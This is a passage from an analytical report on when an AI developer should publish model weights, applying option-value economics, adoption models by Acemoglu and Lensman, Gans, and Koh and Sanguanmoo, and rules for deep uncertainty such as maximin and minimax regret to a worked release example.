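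A warning about a release can be tested only if the developer goes ahead anyway. Suppose a forecaster predicts that criminals will use a model in a major fraud if its weights become public. If this persuades the developer to keep the weights private, nobody learns whether the warning was right. Only warnings that failed to persuade can therefore be scored, and these may well have been the weakest. If so, a poor record among them would make such warnings in general look less reliable than they are.

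## When is it worth waiting before an act that cannot be undone?

A developer that distrusts its own forecasts can publish a model's weights now, never publish them, or keep them private and decide later. Waiting postpones the benefits of release, but the developer may learn something in the meantime that changes its decision. In the 1970s, economists studying forests and other natural areas worked out how to value that possibility.

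### What the choice to wait is worth

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published the founding papers on this question in 1974. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains their idea with a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is fairly predictable, but nobody knows what the forest's species will be worth. A standard analysis compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever. It leaves out a third choice, which is to keep the forest for now and decide later. Clearing the forest removes that choice because it cannot be restored.

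It is better to compare clearing now with waiting for new information and then choosing whichever option looks best. This comparison sets a stricter test for clearing. Arrow and Fisher concluded in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the act is irreversible and delay brings information. It exists even for someone indifferent to risk, because the calculation uses ordinary expected values.

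Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to business in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. In one example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year, which sells for $200. Next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, investing now is worth $600 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 on average, even though the firm loses a year's sales. A firm that invests now gives up the option to wait, and Dixit and Pindyck count the value of that option as part of the cost of investing.

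### A release that is worth making, but not yet

The same arithmetic applies to publishing the weights of a model that will be either benign or harmful once it is public. In this example, a benign release gains 5 in each of two periods, while a harmful one loses 60 whether the developer releases it in the first period or the second. The probability of harm, *p*, is 0.1, and waiting one period reveals whether the model is benign or harmful.

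| | If benign (90%) | If harmful (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 10 | −60 | 3 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is worth more than publishing now, even though publishing now has a positive expected value. Waiting gives up 4.5 in expected benefits from the first period but avoids 6 in expected harm, so its option value is 1.5. The developer should be willing to spend up to that amount on a delay. A developer that compared publishing now only with never publishing would go ahead and lose this value.

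The option to wait also lowers the risk that a developer should accept. If the only alternative is never to publish, publishing is worthwhile when

10(1 − *p*) − 60*p* > 0,

or when *p* is below 1/7, about 14%. If the developer can wait, publishing now must beat 5(1 − *p*), and the limit falls to 1/13, about 8%.

Suppose waiting reveals the truth only with probability *r*, not always as the example has assumed so far. If the developer learns nothing, one period of benefits remains, and publishing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 60 = −1.5. The developer therefore keeps the weights private, which is worth 0. This makes waiting worth 4.5*r*, which exceeds the 3 from publishing immediately only when *r* is greater than 2/3. As the OECD chapter notes, delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce ignorance.

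Developers are more likely to get silence than proof of safety. If a harmful model gives itself away during the wait with probability *s*, and a benign one shows nothing, publishing after a silent period is worth

4.5 − 6(1 − *s*).

Waiting is better than publishing now only when *s* is above 3/4. A danger like the slow hazard considered earlier would have a 1.3% chance of showing within three months, which is far too low to justify waiting.

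Economists have few measurements of option value. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, though it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up an Iowa lake, the chance to learn more before committing accounted for over three-quarters of what they would pay.

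### Why better future information need not mean more caution

Someone who expects to know more later should commit to less now in some cases, but not all. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, worked out which cases by comparing two versions of a decision that start from the same beliefs and differ only in how much the decision-maker will learn before choosing again.

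When the first choice is all or nothing, the intuition is correct. Someone who has committed irrevocably cannot use later information, so better information leaves the value of committing unchanged and can only raise the value of holding back. In the release example, a higher *r* makes waiting more valuable, but the value of publishing now stays at 3. Epstein considered this result trivial to prove and included it mainly as a contrast with harder cases.

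When people can commit by degrees, the prospect of better information does not always favor a smaller first commitment, *x*. The marginal value of *x*, meaning the value of committing slightly more, depends on what the decision-maker later believes. Better information spreads those later beliefs further apart. If the marginal value is a concave function of belief, this spread lowers its average, and the best *x* falls. If the function is convex, the best *x* rises. If it is neither, the best *x* can rise or fall, depending on what kind of information arrives.

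Epstein showed that a planner who expects to learn more about the value of farmland will pave less of it today. But he found no clear result for savings. Spending money is irreversible, yet people who will learn about their future sooner don't always spend less now, partly because they can adjust their plans earlier and may need less in reserve.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for substances that may prove toxic. The prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting back on them sooner only if people's prudence, which measures how strongly uncertainty makes them save, is more than twice their risk aversion. In a standard family of utility functions, risk aversion is γ/*c* and prudence is (γ + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption and γ sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Expected progress then justifies cutting back sooner only if γ < 1.

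*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the cautious response holds more widely than economists generally recognise, so these exceptions may be less common than they seem. It also reports that Epstein's condition applies to more kinds of problem than earlier work indicated. The cautious response holds whenever information is worth more to someone with more flexibility, and fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

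A developer either publishes a model's weights or doesn't, so this is the simple case, in which the prospect of better information never strengthens the argument for publishing today. The exceptions matter more for a hosted model, where the developer chooses how widely to offer access. But Epstein's results all assume that the information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does.

### When delay is also irreversible

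The release example already includes the benefits lost during a delay, but it assumes that a late release does as much good in the second period as an early one. If delay reduces that gain from 5 to *g*, waiting is worth 0.9*g*, which exceeds 3 only when *g* is above 3.33. A delay that removes more than a third of the later benefit is therefore not worthwhile, even if it reveals the truth with certainty. A loss that large could occur if another developer released a similar model first.

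Climate policy has the same problem. Delaying action avoids sunk costs if warming proves mild, but it also allows irreversible warming. The OECD chapter recommends counting both kinds of loss.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case that delay can itself be irreversible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to launch an AI far more capable than people. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and supposes that such an AI could cure ageing and raise the average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. If a launch carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life when

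(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal.

The choice is less stark if safety research lowers the risk over time. Let *P* be the current risk of a fatal launch, *k* the yearly rate at which research reduces it, and *m* the share of people who die each year without the new medicine. In a simplified version of Bostrom's model, which ignores the years people live before the launch, it is worth waiting as long as

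*kP* / (1 − *P*) > *m*.

The left side is the proportional yearly improvement in the chance of a successful launch. If people have 40 years left to live on average, *m* is about 2.5%. Under this rule, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately because waiting adds too little safety. From the same starting risk, the best delay is nine years if the risk falls by about 10% a year, and three years if it falls by 63% a year.

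Bostrom's fuller model has the same pattern. Launching at once is usually best when the initial risk is low, and for most other starting points the best delay is less than ten years. Discounting future life-years at 3% makes the delays longer, because the centuries gained by a successful launch count for less. Under many assumptions, he recommends building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

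These results count only the interests of people alive now. By contrast, Bostrom notes, his earlier work concluded that for future generations even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that an overall judgement would also have to consider other important factors. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

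The 97% figure does not apply to publishing one model's weights. It depends on a benefit of more than 1,000 extra years of life that people must forgo while they wait, but a developer that keeps weights private can still let medical researchers use the hosted model.

### Adopting a technology while learning about its dangers

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) extends the logic of waiting from one release to a whole economy. In the model, each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology's quality grows at rate *g*ₙ, faster than the old one's rate of *g*ₒ. But the new technology has a probability *p* of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive at an average rate of λ a year.

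If the disaster strikes, it damages every sector that uses the new technology, in proportion to the technology's quality. Each of those sectors then has a probability η of being unable to switch back to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools that cannot stop using chatbots even after learning that the chatbots harm students.

Each year without a disaster makes everyone somewhat more confident that none is coming:

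d*p*/d*t* = −λ*p*(1 − *p*).

Bayes' rule lowers *p* continuously as long as the record stays clean. In their numerical example, *p* starts at 20% and λ is 5% a year, so *p* falls by about 0.8 percentage points in the first year and reaches 8.4% after 20 years.

A planner acting for society adopts the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage. At any moment, it should be in use wherever the potential damage, measured as a multiple of the sector's output, is below a threshold *D*. If the technology suits all sectors equally well, as in the example, the threshold is

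*D* = 1 + (ρ − *g*ₙ) × [(1 − 1/*Q*) / (*p*λη) − 1 / (*Q*(ρ − *g*ₒ))].

Here ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future, and *Q* is the new technology's quality divided by the old one's. The first term in the square brackets is the new technology's current advantage divided by the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector. This term grows as *p* falls. The second term is the output from the old technology that a trapped sector would lose.

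The table applies this formula to the example, in which ρ is 4%, *g*ₒ is 2%, half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and potential damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output.

| Years without a disaster | Probability of disaster | Sectors adopting if quality grows 2.6% a year | Sectors adopting if quality grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
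| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. Surprisingly, a faster-improving technology spreads more slowly after the first few decades. This is partly because potential damage grows with quality, so a sector that cannot stop using the technology faces larger losses every year. Also, when growth is nearly as fast as discounting, benefits far in the future count almost as much as benefits today, so a short delay loses little of the total benefit. At year 20 the faster-improving technology is slightly more widely used, but only because its advantage over the old one has built up sooner.

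The result depends on damage growing as capability grows. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the damage in each sector at least equals the benefit, and they acknowledge that faster adoption could become optimal if regulation prevented misuse. They set the 20% starting risk by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts and describe the uncertainty about all such values as huge, so their 40 to 60 years is not a forecast for AI.

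Their model also shows why private firms may adopt a technology too early: they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. In the release example, a developer that would bear only 20 of the 60 in harm values publishing now at 9 − 2 = 7, compared with 4.5 for waiting. It would therefore publish, even though waiting is better for society as a whole. As one remedy, they propose a regulatory sandbox that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

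All these results assume *learning by waiting*, which means that information arrives over time without wider deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mainly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. The assumption seems reasonable for a flaw that researchers can find in a laboratory, but less plausible for a social harm that appears only when millions of people use a model.

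### When only deployment reveals the harm

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaces that assumption with *learning by doing*, in which society gains information only through wider deployment. In his two-period model, society first chooses a level of adoption, *x*, between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b* per period and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. If the technology is harmful, society discovers this in the first period with probability *x*.

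Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Full adoption then settles the question by the second period, and people can abandon a harmful technology after one period of damage. With the second period discounted by a factor β, this is worthwhile when

*p* < (1 + β)*b* / (*d* + β*b*).

(The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoff equation implies a plus.) With *b* = 1, *d* = 4 and β = 0.9, the limit is 39%, compared with 25% without learning. A pessimist may therefore want to adopt the technology quickly to find out whether it is safe.

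If adoption is irreversible, early users are stuck with any harm they discover. As long as a clean first period would lead to full adoption in the second, the expected payoff is

(*x* + β)(*b* − *pd*) + β*px*(1 − *x*)(*d* − *b*).

The second part of this sum is the value of learning. Raising *x* makes a harm more likely to show, but leaves a smaller share of the economy, 1 − *x*, that can be protected once the harm is discovered. The best choice is often a partial rollout, as the table shows for the same figures. In the last row, laboratory research has a 50% chance of finding a harm if one exists.

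| How society learns | Best first-period adoption if *p* is 20% | Best first-period adoption if *p* is 28% |
|---|---|---|
| It does not learn | 100% | 0% |
| By deploying, reversibly | 100% | 100% |
| By deploying, irreversibly | 69% | 42% |
| By waiting, with irreversible adoption | 0% | 0% |

The prospect of learning about a technology by using it makes optimists more cautious about adopting it and pessimists less cautious. The best policy for the same irreversible technology, given the same beliefs, ranges from no adoption to adoption across more than two-thirds of the economy, depending on how information arrives.

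Gans does not claim that deployment is always the better way to learn about a product. Laboratory learning takes only time and works well when a product behaves in use as it does under study, as drugs and building materials do. He thinks it is poor at detecting effects that depend on how people respond to one another. A change to a social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless at first and alter behaviour only once it is in wide use.

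### A limit on the speed of scaling

People learn about most technologies both by using them more widely and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models this by making what people know depend on both the technology's scale and the date. Some side effects may become visible only after the technology has been in wide use for long enough. The model also assumes that scale can grow but never shrink.

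A firm chooses how fast to scale up, and a regulator sets the rules. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it is also too eager to scale up, because it gains disproportionately if the technology turns out well or bears too little of the harm if it turns out badly. The regulator could respond with taxes, a fixed cap, or many other policies.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that none of these gives a better worst-case guarantee than an adaptive speed limit. To set one, the regulator works out how fast it would scale the technology if it were in control and knew only what is public. That path becomes a ceiling, which changes as information arrives. The firm may go slower than the ceiling without penalty.

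The proof has two parts. First, if the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no policy can beat the path the regulator would choose for itself, so that path sets an upper bound on the guarantee. The second, harder part shows that the speed limit always does at least as well as this bound. Under the limit, the firm can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. An eager firm does this only when it has bad news or sees enough value in waiting for more information, and in either case society on average does no worse than on the regulator's path.

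For example, a regulator might let a company offer a system to 10% of a market this year. If private tests worried the company, it could stop at 5%, and the public would benefit from information that the regulator never saw. A tax would need more careful design, because it could change the company's reasons for stopping.

If the number of possible scales is finite, the adaptive limit is also the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would have no reason to replace partway through. If companies think a rule might be replaced, they may adjust their behaviour in the hope of getting a better one.

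The guarantee holds whatever the firm privately knows or wants, but it assumes that everyone agrees on the starting probability that the technology is harmful. Regulators who cannot settle on one probability need a different kind of rule.

### What happens during the wait

Waiting gives people time to reduce a danger as well as learn about it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a harmful technology may become safe while people develop defences. The value of a delay then depends on how productive that work is, which nobody has measured.

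*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines two promises that regulators might make about advanced AI, to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe and to limit how far development falls behind schedule. In its scenario, the final model's monthly risk without protection is about 57 times the permitted level, so safety research has to halve that risk 5.8 times. If the company devotes all its computing power to safety, this takes at least 17.2 months.

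The schedule allows 30 months: 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay. It is therefore impossible to keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed. One way to keep them is to do the safety research first and then follow the original development path. If research is only just productive enough for this policy, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers also lose 13% of the value of five years of service. Gan takes the scenario's main figures from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they illustrate the trade-off rather than measure it.

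*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that can make cheap, reversible patches or costly changes that are harder to reverse, such as adopting a new base model. It predicts that the company will publish fewer performance and safety results just before a major release. Nobody has confirmed this yet, but Buhai suggests testing it with evaluation cards and release notes. If the prediction is correct, outsiders will have the least new evidence just before the decisions that are hardest to undo.

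Businesses that buy AI also have to decide whether to wait. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, argues that rapid progress can justify running a pilot while delaying full adoption, because a system installed now may miss many later improvements. A pilot is better than waiting only if what the business learns is worth more than the pilot costs. Tewari works for a venture capital firm, and his argument is based on a model, without data from actual companies.

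### Where publishing weights does not fit

Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. Published weights are available to every sector at once, and to criminals, so the planner has to consider the average damage instead of the lowest. In the slower-growing example, the average damage is three times a sector's output. Gradual adoption begins at about year 18, but under their formula, adopting AI across the whole economy at once would wait until about year 35, or about year 45 if no sector could switch back after a disaster.

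Gans's model has a similar difficulty. A partial rollout is valuable because part of the economy is still uncommitted when a harm appears. A developer deciding whether to publish an AI model's weights can choose only no release (*x* = 0) or full release (*x* = 1), and the value of learning is zero at both. People may learn a great deal after publication, but the developer can't use any of it to protect them from that AI model.

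A cap on the number of users also cannot be enforced once the weights are public, because neither the developer nor a regulator can slow the use of downloaded copies. Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach fits better if scale means the capability of the strongest open model, which can rise but never fall. A regulator could then limit how much each new open release adds to that capability, and revise the limit as evidence comes in. But this would work only if the limit applied to every developer able to publish a comparable model.

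Hosting a model keeps much of the flexibility that publishing it gives up. In the release example, suppose a hosted version delivers a fraction *f* of the benefits, and the developer shuts down a harmful model before it does any damage. Hosting for both periods is worth 9*f*, so it beats publishing now if *f* is more than a third, even if the developer learns nothing. The case for publishing then depends on benefits that hosting cannot provide, such as letting a hospital keep its records on site.

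Hosting also lets the developer learn from real use while keeping the option to withdraw the model, but it reveals little about what people would do with copies that nobody monitors. Malicious fine-tuning before release can reveal some of this, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did. For harms that come from many people modifying and combining models over several years, the chance of learning the truth before release may stay close to zero however long the developer waits, in which case waiting adds little. As that chance falls towards zero, the highest tolerable *p* in the example rises from 1/13 back towards 1/7, the limit for a developer that must publish now or never.

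## Which decision rule fits when the probabilities are unreliable?

The two-period release example set the probability of harm, *p*, to 0.1, and its result depends heavily on that figure. If the developer must publish now or never, publishing is worthwhile only when *p* is below 1/7. But when harms take years to appear, a developer may have no good reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2. In this situation, called *deep uncertainty*, the evidence does not support a single probability for the outcomes that matter.

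Suppose the developer's advisers agree only that *p* lies between 0.01 and 0.3. Publishing now has an expected value of 10 − 70*p*, which is 9.3 if *p* is 0.01 and −11 if *p* is 0.3. The developer can't use expected value to decide without choosing a single value for *p*, so statisticians and economists have proposed rules that don't require one.

### What each rule compares

Under the expected value rule, the developer multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds the results for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. This rule, which the report has used so far, requires a single value of *p*.

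*Maximin* needs no probabilities. The developer finds the worst possible outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald's 1950 work.

A year later Leonard Savage proposed *minimax regret*, which measures each option against what the developer could have had. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the value of option *c* when the true state of the world is *s*, the regret of choosing *c* is

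max *w*(*d*, *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*),

where the maximum is over every available option *d*. The developer finds the largest regret each option could bring and picks the option for which it is smallest.

Climate economists use a regret-based rule when they can't agree on a model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from the published literature. The researchers averaged over uncertain parameters within each version. They used regret across versions because there is no strong consensus on the probability that any one version is right. A developer could likewise average over the uncertainties for which tests provide frequencies and use regret for the rest.

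Someone who can't settle on a single probability may still be able to give a range. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed calculating an option's expected value under every probability in a set and judging the option by the lowest result. Their rule explains why many people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. No single probability fits this preference, because it would have to put both red and black below 50% in the second urn. But if the share of red in that urn could be anything from 0 to 100%, a bet that pays $100 on either colour has a worst-case expected value of $0, compared with $50 for the known urn.

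### The release example under four rules

Publishing now gains 10 if the model is benign and loses 60 if it is harmful. Waiting for full information gains 5 if the model is benign and 0 if it is harmful. Never publishing gains 0 in either case. The table applies each rule to these figures.

| Rule | Publish now | Wait, learn, decide | Never publish | Choice if now or never | Choice if waiting is possible |
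|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, *p* = 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | 0 | Publish | Wait |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −60 | 0 | 0 | Never | Wait or never |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 60 | 5 | 10 | Never | Wait |
| Worst-case expectation, *p* from 0.01 to 0.3 | −11 | 3.5 | 0 | Never | Wait |

An option's regret is how far its result falls short of the best result in the same state. If the model is benign, the best result is 10, so waiting has a regret of 5 and never publishing has a regret of 10. If the model is harmful, the best result is 0, so publishing has a regret of 60. The worst-case expectations all use the highest probability of harm in the range, where publishing is worth 10 − 21 = −11 and waiting is worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

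If the choice is now or never, a developer using expected value with *p* = 0.1 publishes, and a developer using any of the other rules does not. If waiting brings full information, a developer using any rule except maximin waits. Maximin ranks waiting and never publishing equally, because the worst outcome of each is 0. The expected-value result depends on *p*. A developer convinced that *p* is 0.01 would publish at once, because publishing is worth 9.3 and waiting only 4.95.

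A hosted version also gains 5 or 0 if it delivers half the benefits and the developer can shut it down in time. The four rules then give the same answers as they do for waiting, even if the developer never learns anything.

If the developer would learn nothing by waiting and hosting is ruled out, the choice is again between publishing now and never publishing. If waiting has a chance *r* of revealing the truth, it is better by expected value only when *r* is above 2/3. The largest regret from waiting is 10 − 5*r*, which is below the 10 from never publishing for any *r* above zero. The worst-case expectation from waiting is 3.5*r*, which is also above the zero from never publishing. A developer using either of these last two rules will wait for even a slim chance of an answer. The choice of rule matters most when developers can't wait or would learn little by waiting, and they would probably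 learn little about slow social harms.

### Rules that take no account of how likely the harm is

Maximin would block nearly every new product, because nearly every one has some conceivable outcome worse than not launching it. If the loss in the example were 1 instead of 60, and its probability were one in a million, maximin would still rule out publishing, because −1 is worse than 0. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of the models used in climate economics, describes maximin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so.

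Savage had a different complaint, that a decision-maker following the rule might ignore even extensive information. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler, 2015) examines this complaint. The tie in the table is a mild example. If a test reveals the truth but lowers every payoff by 0.01, the worst outcome of waiting falls to −0.01, and a developer following the rule should refuse the test. Under minimax regret, the developer would accept any reduction up to 5 to get the test. Sadler notes that Parmigiani later made the same complaint about minimax regret, so it may not have this advantage in every problem.

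A defender of maximin can break the tie by adding a rule that an option wins if it is never worse and sometimes better. That rule doesn't help if the test has any downside. Maximin is easier to defend when the worst outcome is catastrophic and the safe option gives up little. But a developer has to look at the stakes to know whether that is so, and maximin alone provides no way to weigh them against each other.

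Minimax regret depends on the size of the possible gain and loss but not on their probability. If the only options are to publish or never publish, the developer publishes when the possible loss is smaller than the possible gain. It would make the same choice by expected value if it thought harm and benefit equally likely. Even a one-in-a-million chance of losing 60 would stop the release if the possible gain were less than 60.

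If the developer has a range for *p*, it can repair the rule by calculating regret at each probability in the range instead of in each state. The largest regret from never publishing is 9.3, at a probability of 0.01, and the largest from publishing is 11, at 0.3. The developer therefore still holds back, but by a small margin. With two options, this method gives the same choice as expected value at the midpoint of the range, here 0.155, which is slightly above the limit of 1/7. If the advisers had put the top of the range at 0.27, the developer would publish.

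### Which options and dangers are on the list

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the developer then rejects can change its decision. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to publish a smaller model that gains 5 if benign and loses 6 if harmful. Its largest regret is 6 if it publishes and 5 if it doesn't, so it holds back. If it could also publish the full model, which gains 10 if benign and loses 60 if harmful, the largest regret from publishing nothing would rise to 10, while that from publishing the smaller model would stay at 6. The developer would then publish the smaller model.

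Nehring (2009) argues in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* that a robust choice is one that holds up well against the available alternatives, so it can legitimately depend on what those alternatives are. This defence is fair for a person choosing in good faith. It is less reassuring when a company writes its own list of options, because the company can make the release it wants look moderate by including a more extreme one.

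The list of possible states matters as much. The example could include a third state, in which the model is benign but withholding it in the first period leaves defenders unable to prevent an attack that causes a loss of 60. In that state, publishing gains 10, waiting loses 55 and never publishing loses 60. The largest regrets are then 60 for publishing, 65 for waiting and 70 for never publishing, so minimax regret favours publishing at once, however unlikely the third state is.

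Standard decision theory has no test for whether a state belongs on the list. Dominitz and Manski (2026) consider the usual yes-or-no treatment too rigid. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, they propose giving each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one, so raising one doesn't require lowering the others. The developer multiplies each regret by the membership of its state. If the third possibility gets 0.2 and the other two get 1, the largest weighted regrets are 60 for publishing, 13 for waiting and 14 for never publishing, so waiting is again the best choice. Publishing would be the best choice only if the third possibility had a membership above about 0.92.

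Dominitz and Manski also set three tests for any rule that uses these weights. One is that a choice that would be best in some state should not stop being selected merely because that state's degree of membership rises. Weighted versions of expected value and minimax regret always pass all three, while weighted maximin often fails. But Dominitz and Manski accept that the degrees are subjective, and they chose a term that doesn't suggest a particular interpretation. So the developer still has to explain why it gave the attack a weight of 0.2 and not 0.95.

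### Where a range of probabilities comes from

Critics of ranges usually complain that people can set them to get the answer they want. Under the worst-case rule, the now-or-never choice depends only on the top of the range. Few advisers could defend choosing 0.14 over 0.15 as the top, yet the developer goes ahead at 0.14, where publishing is worth 0.2, and holds back at 0.15, where it is worth −0.5.

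Gilboa and Schmeidler start from conditions on a person's preferences, including that mixing two equally attractive gambles never makes things worse. They prove that anyone who meets these conditions acts as though judging each option by its lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities, and that the person's preferences determine the set. Because the set is inferred from choices the person already makes, the theorem doesn't establish which set the evidence supports.

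Choosing a single probability is no less arbitrary. An old suggestion is to give all possibilities the same probability when nothing favours one over another, but *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) objects that the answer then depends on how finely someone divides them. With one benign state and one harmful state, *p* is 1/2 and publishing is worth −25. If an adviser splits the benign state into seven varieties, without learning anything new about the model, *p* falls to 1/8 and publishing is worth 1.25.

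The form of a question can change the estimate enormously. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a post by the blogger titotal, describes a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which college graduates gave a median estimate of 2% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute first gave examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds as "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

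Charles Manski proposes deriving the range from evidence. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) describes partial identification, a set of econometric methods that combine data with assumptions weak enough for most people to accept. These methods usually produce an interval. Stronger assumptions narrow the interval, and because researchers have to state them, critics can see which assumption narrowed it. Manski thinks researchers are tempted to report exact predictions based on fragile assumptions because journals and the public reward definite answers.

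This makes a range less open to manipulation, but the data may not narrow it much. If the evidence rules out no value of *p* between 0 and 1, the worst-case expectation of publishing is −60 and the rule is equivalent to maximin. If the evidence narrows the range to a single point, the rule is equivalent to expected value. A developer with good trials of a fast-acting danger would therefore use something near expected value for that danger, and something close to maximin for slow harms that no test has measured.

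### Searching for an option that holds up

Robust decision making uses computers to improve decisions under deep uncertainty rather than to improve predictions (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). Analysts start with a proposed policy, test it in a very large number of plausible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then use the results to improve the policy or compare it with others.

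Robustness can mean several things. *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?* (McInerney, Lempert and Keller, 2012) defines it as giving up a little expected performance for much better results in the worst cases. It can also mean doing acceptably well across the widest range of futures. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) compares both approaches with a third, keeping options open, in a computer model of a lake. Pollution above an unknown level would trigger eutrophication, an overload of nutrients that may be irreversible. All three approaches led to similar strategies.

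In the release example, suppose an option is acceptable if its expected value is at least 3. Publishing now is acceptable in the lowest 31% of the range for *p*, never publishing is not acceptable anywhere in the range, and waiting with full information is acceptable throughout. If waiting isn't possible, the better option depends on the threshold. Publishing does better when the threshold is 3. If an option only has to avoid an expected loss, never publishing does better, because it is acceptable across the whole range, while publishing is acceptable in 46% of it. Counting shares of the range treats every value of *p* as equally important, which brings back some of the problems with assuming equal probabilities.

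Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, would have experts, officials and the public set the standard together. That seems right for a release that affects all of them, but the process is slow. Finding a robust strategy also requires many options to choose from. Lempert and Collins found that robust strategies may be preferable to the expected-value optimum when uncertainty is deep enough and the set of options rich enough. A developer with only two options would do better to look for a third, such as hosting the model or publishing a weaker version first.

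### Precaution when delay is dangerous too

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, has a weak and a strong form. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong form forbids anything that could cause such damage until whoever wants to do it has shown that it is safe.

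The weak form prevents a developer from disregarding a harm merely because nobody has proved it, but the developer still has to work out what is cost-effective. At *p* = 0.1, that gives the expected-value answers again, which are to publish if the choice is now or never and to wait if waiting brings full information. Both answers depend on the same unreliable *p*.

Under the strong form, the developer may not publish until waiting has shown the model to be benign. This gives a clear answer when withholding the model is harmless. But in the version of the example where withholding allows a preventable attack, publishing and withholding could each cause a loss of 60, so the strong form forbids both. Bostrom's argument about people who die while a cure is delayed raises the same problem on a far larger scale.

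Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that delay and release carry different risks, because a developer can end a delay but can't undo a release. This is a good reason to be more lenient towards delay when its harms build up gradually and the developer can monitor them. The argument fails for people who are harmed during the delay, because ending it doesn't help them. Lempert and Collins suggest that robust approaches keep the spirit of the principle while addressing some of its shortcomings. Here, that would mean testing a delay against the same range of futures as a release.

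### Reporting belief, plausibility and ignorance separately

When a developer asks experts for *p*, the number they give mixes what they know with what they don't. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes using evidence theory to separate the two. Evidence theory is an alternative to probability that mathematicians developed in the 1970s.

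Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. You know of only one star among six faces, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. This is lower than the 1/3 you might estimate from the three faces you have seen. You know two faces are blank, so the evidence against a star is 2/6. Subtracting that from 1 gives the *plausibility*, 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is ignorance. When there is no ignorance, belief, plausibility and probability are equal.

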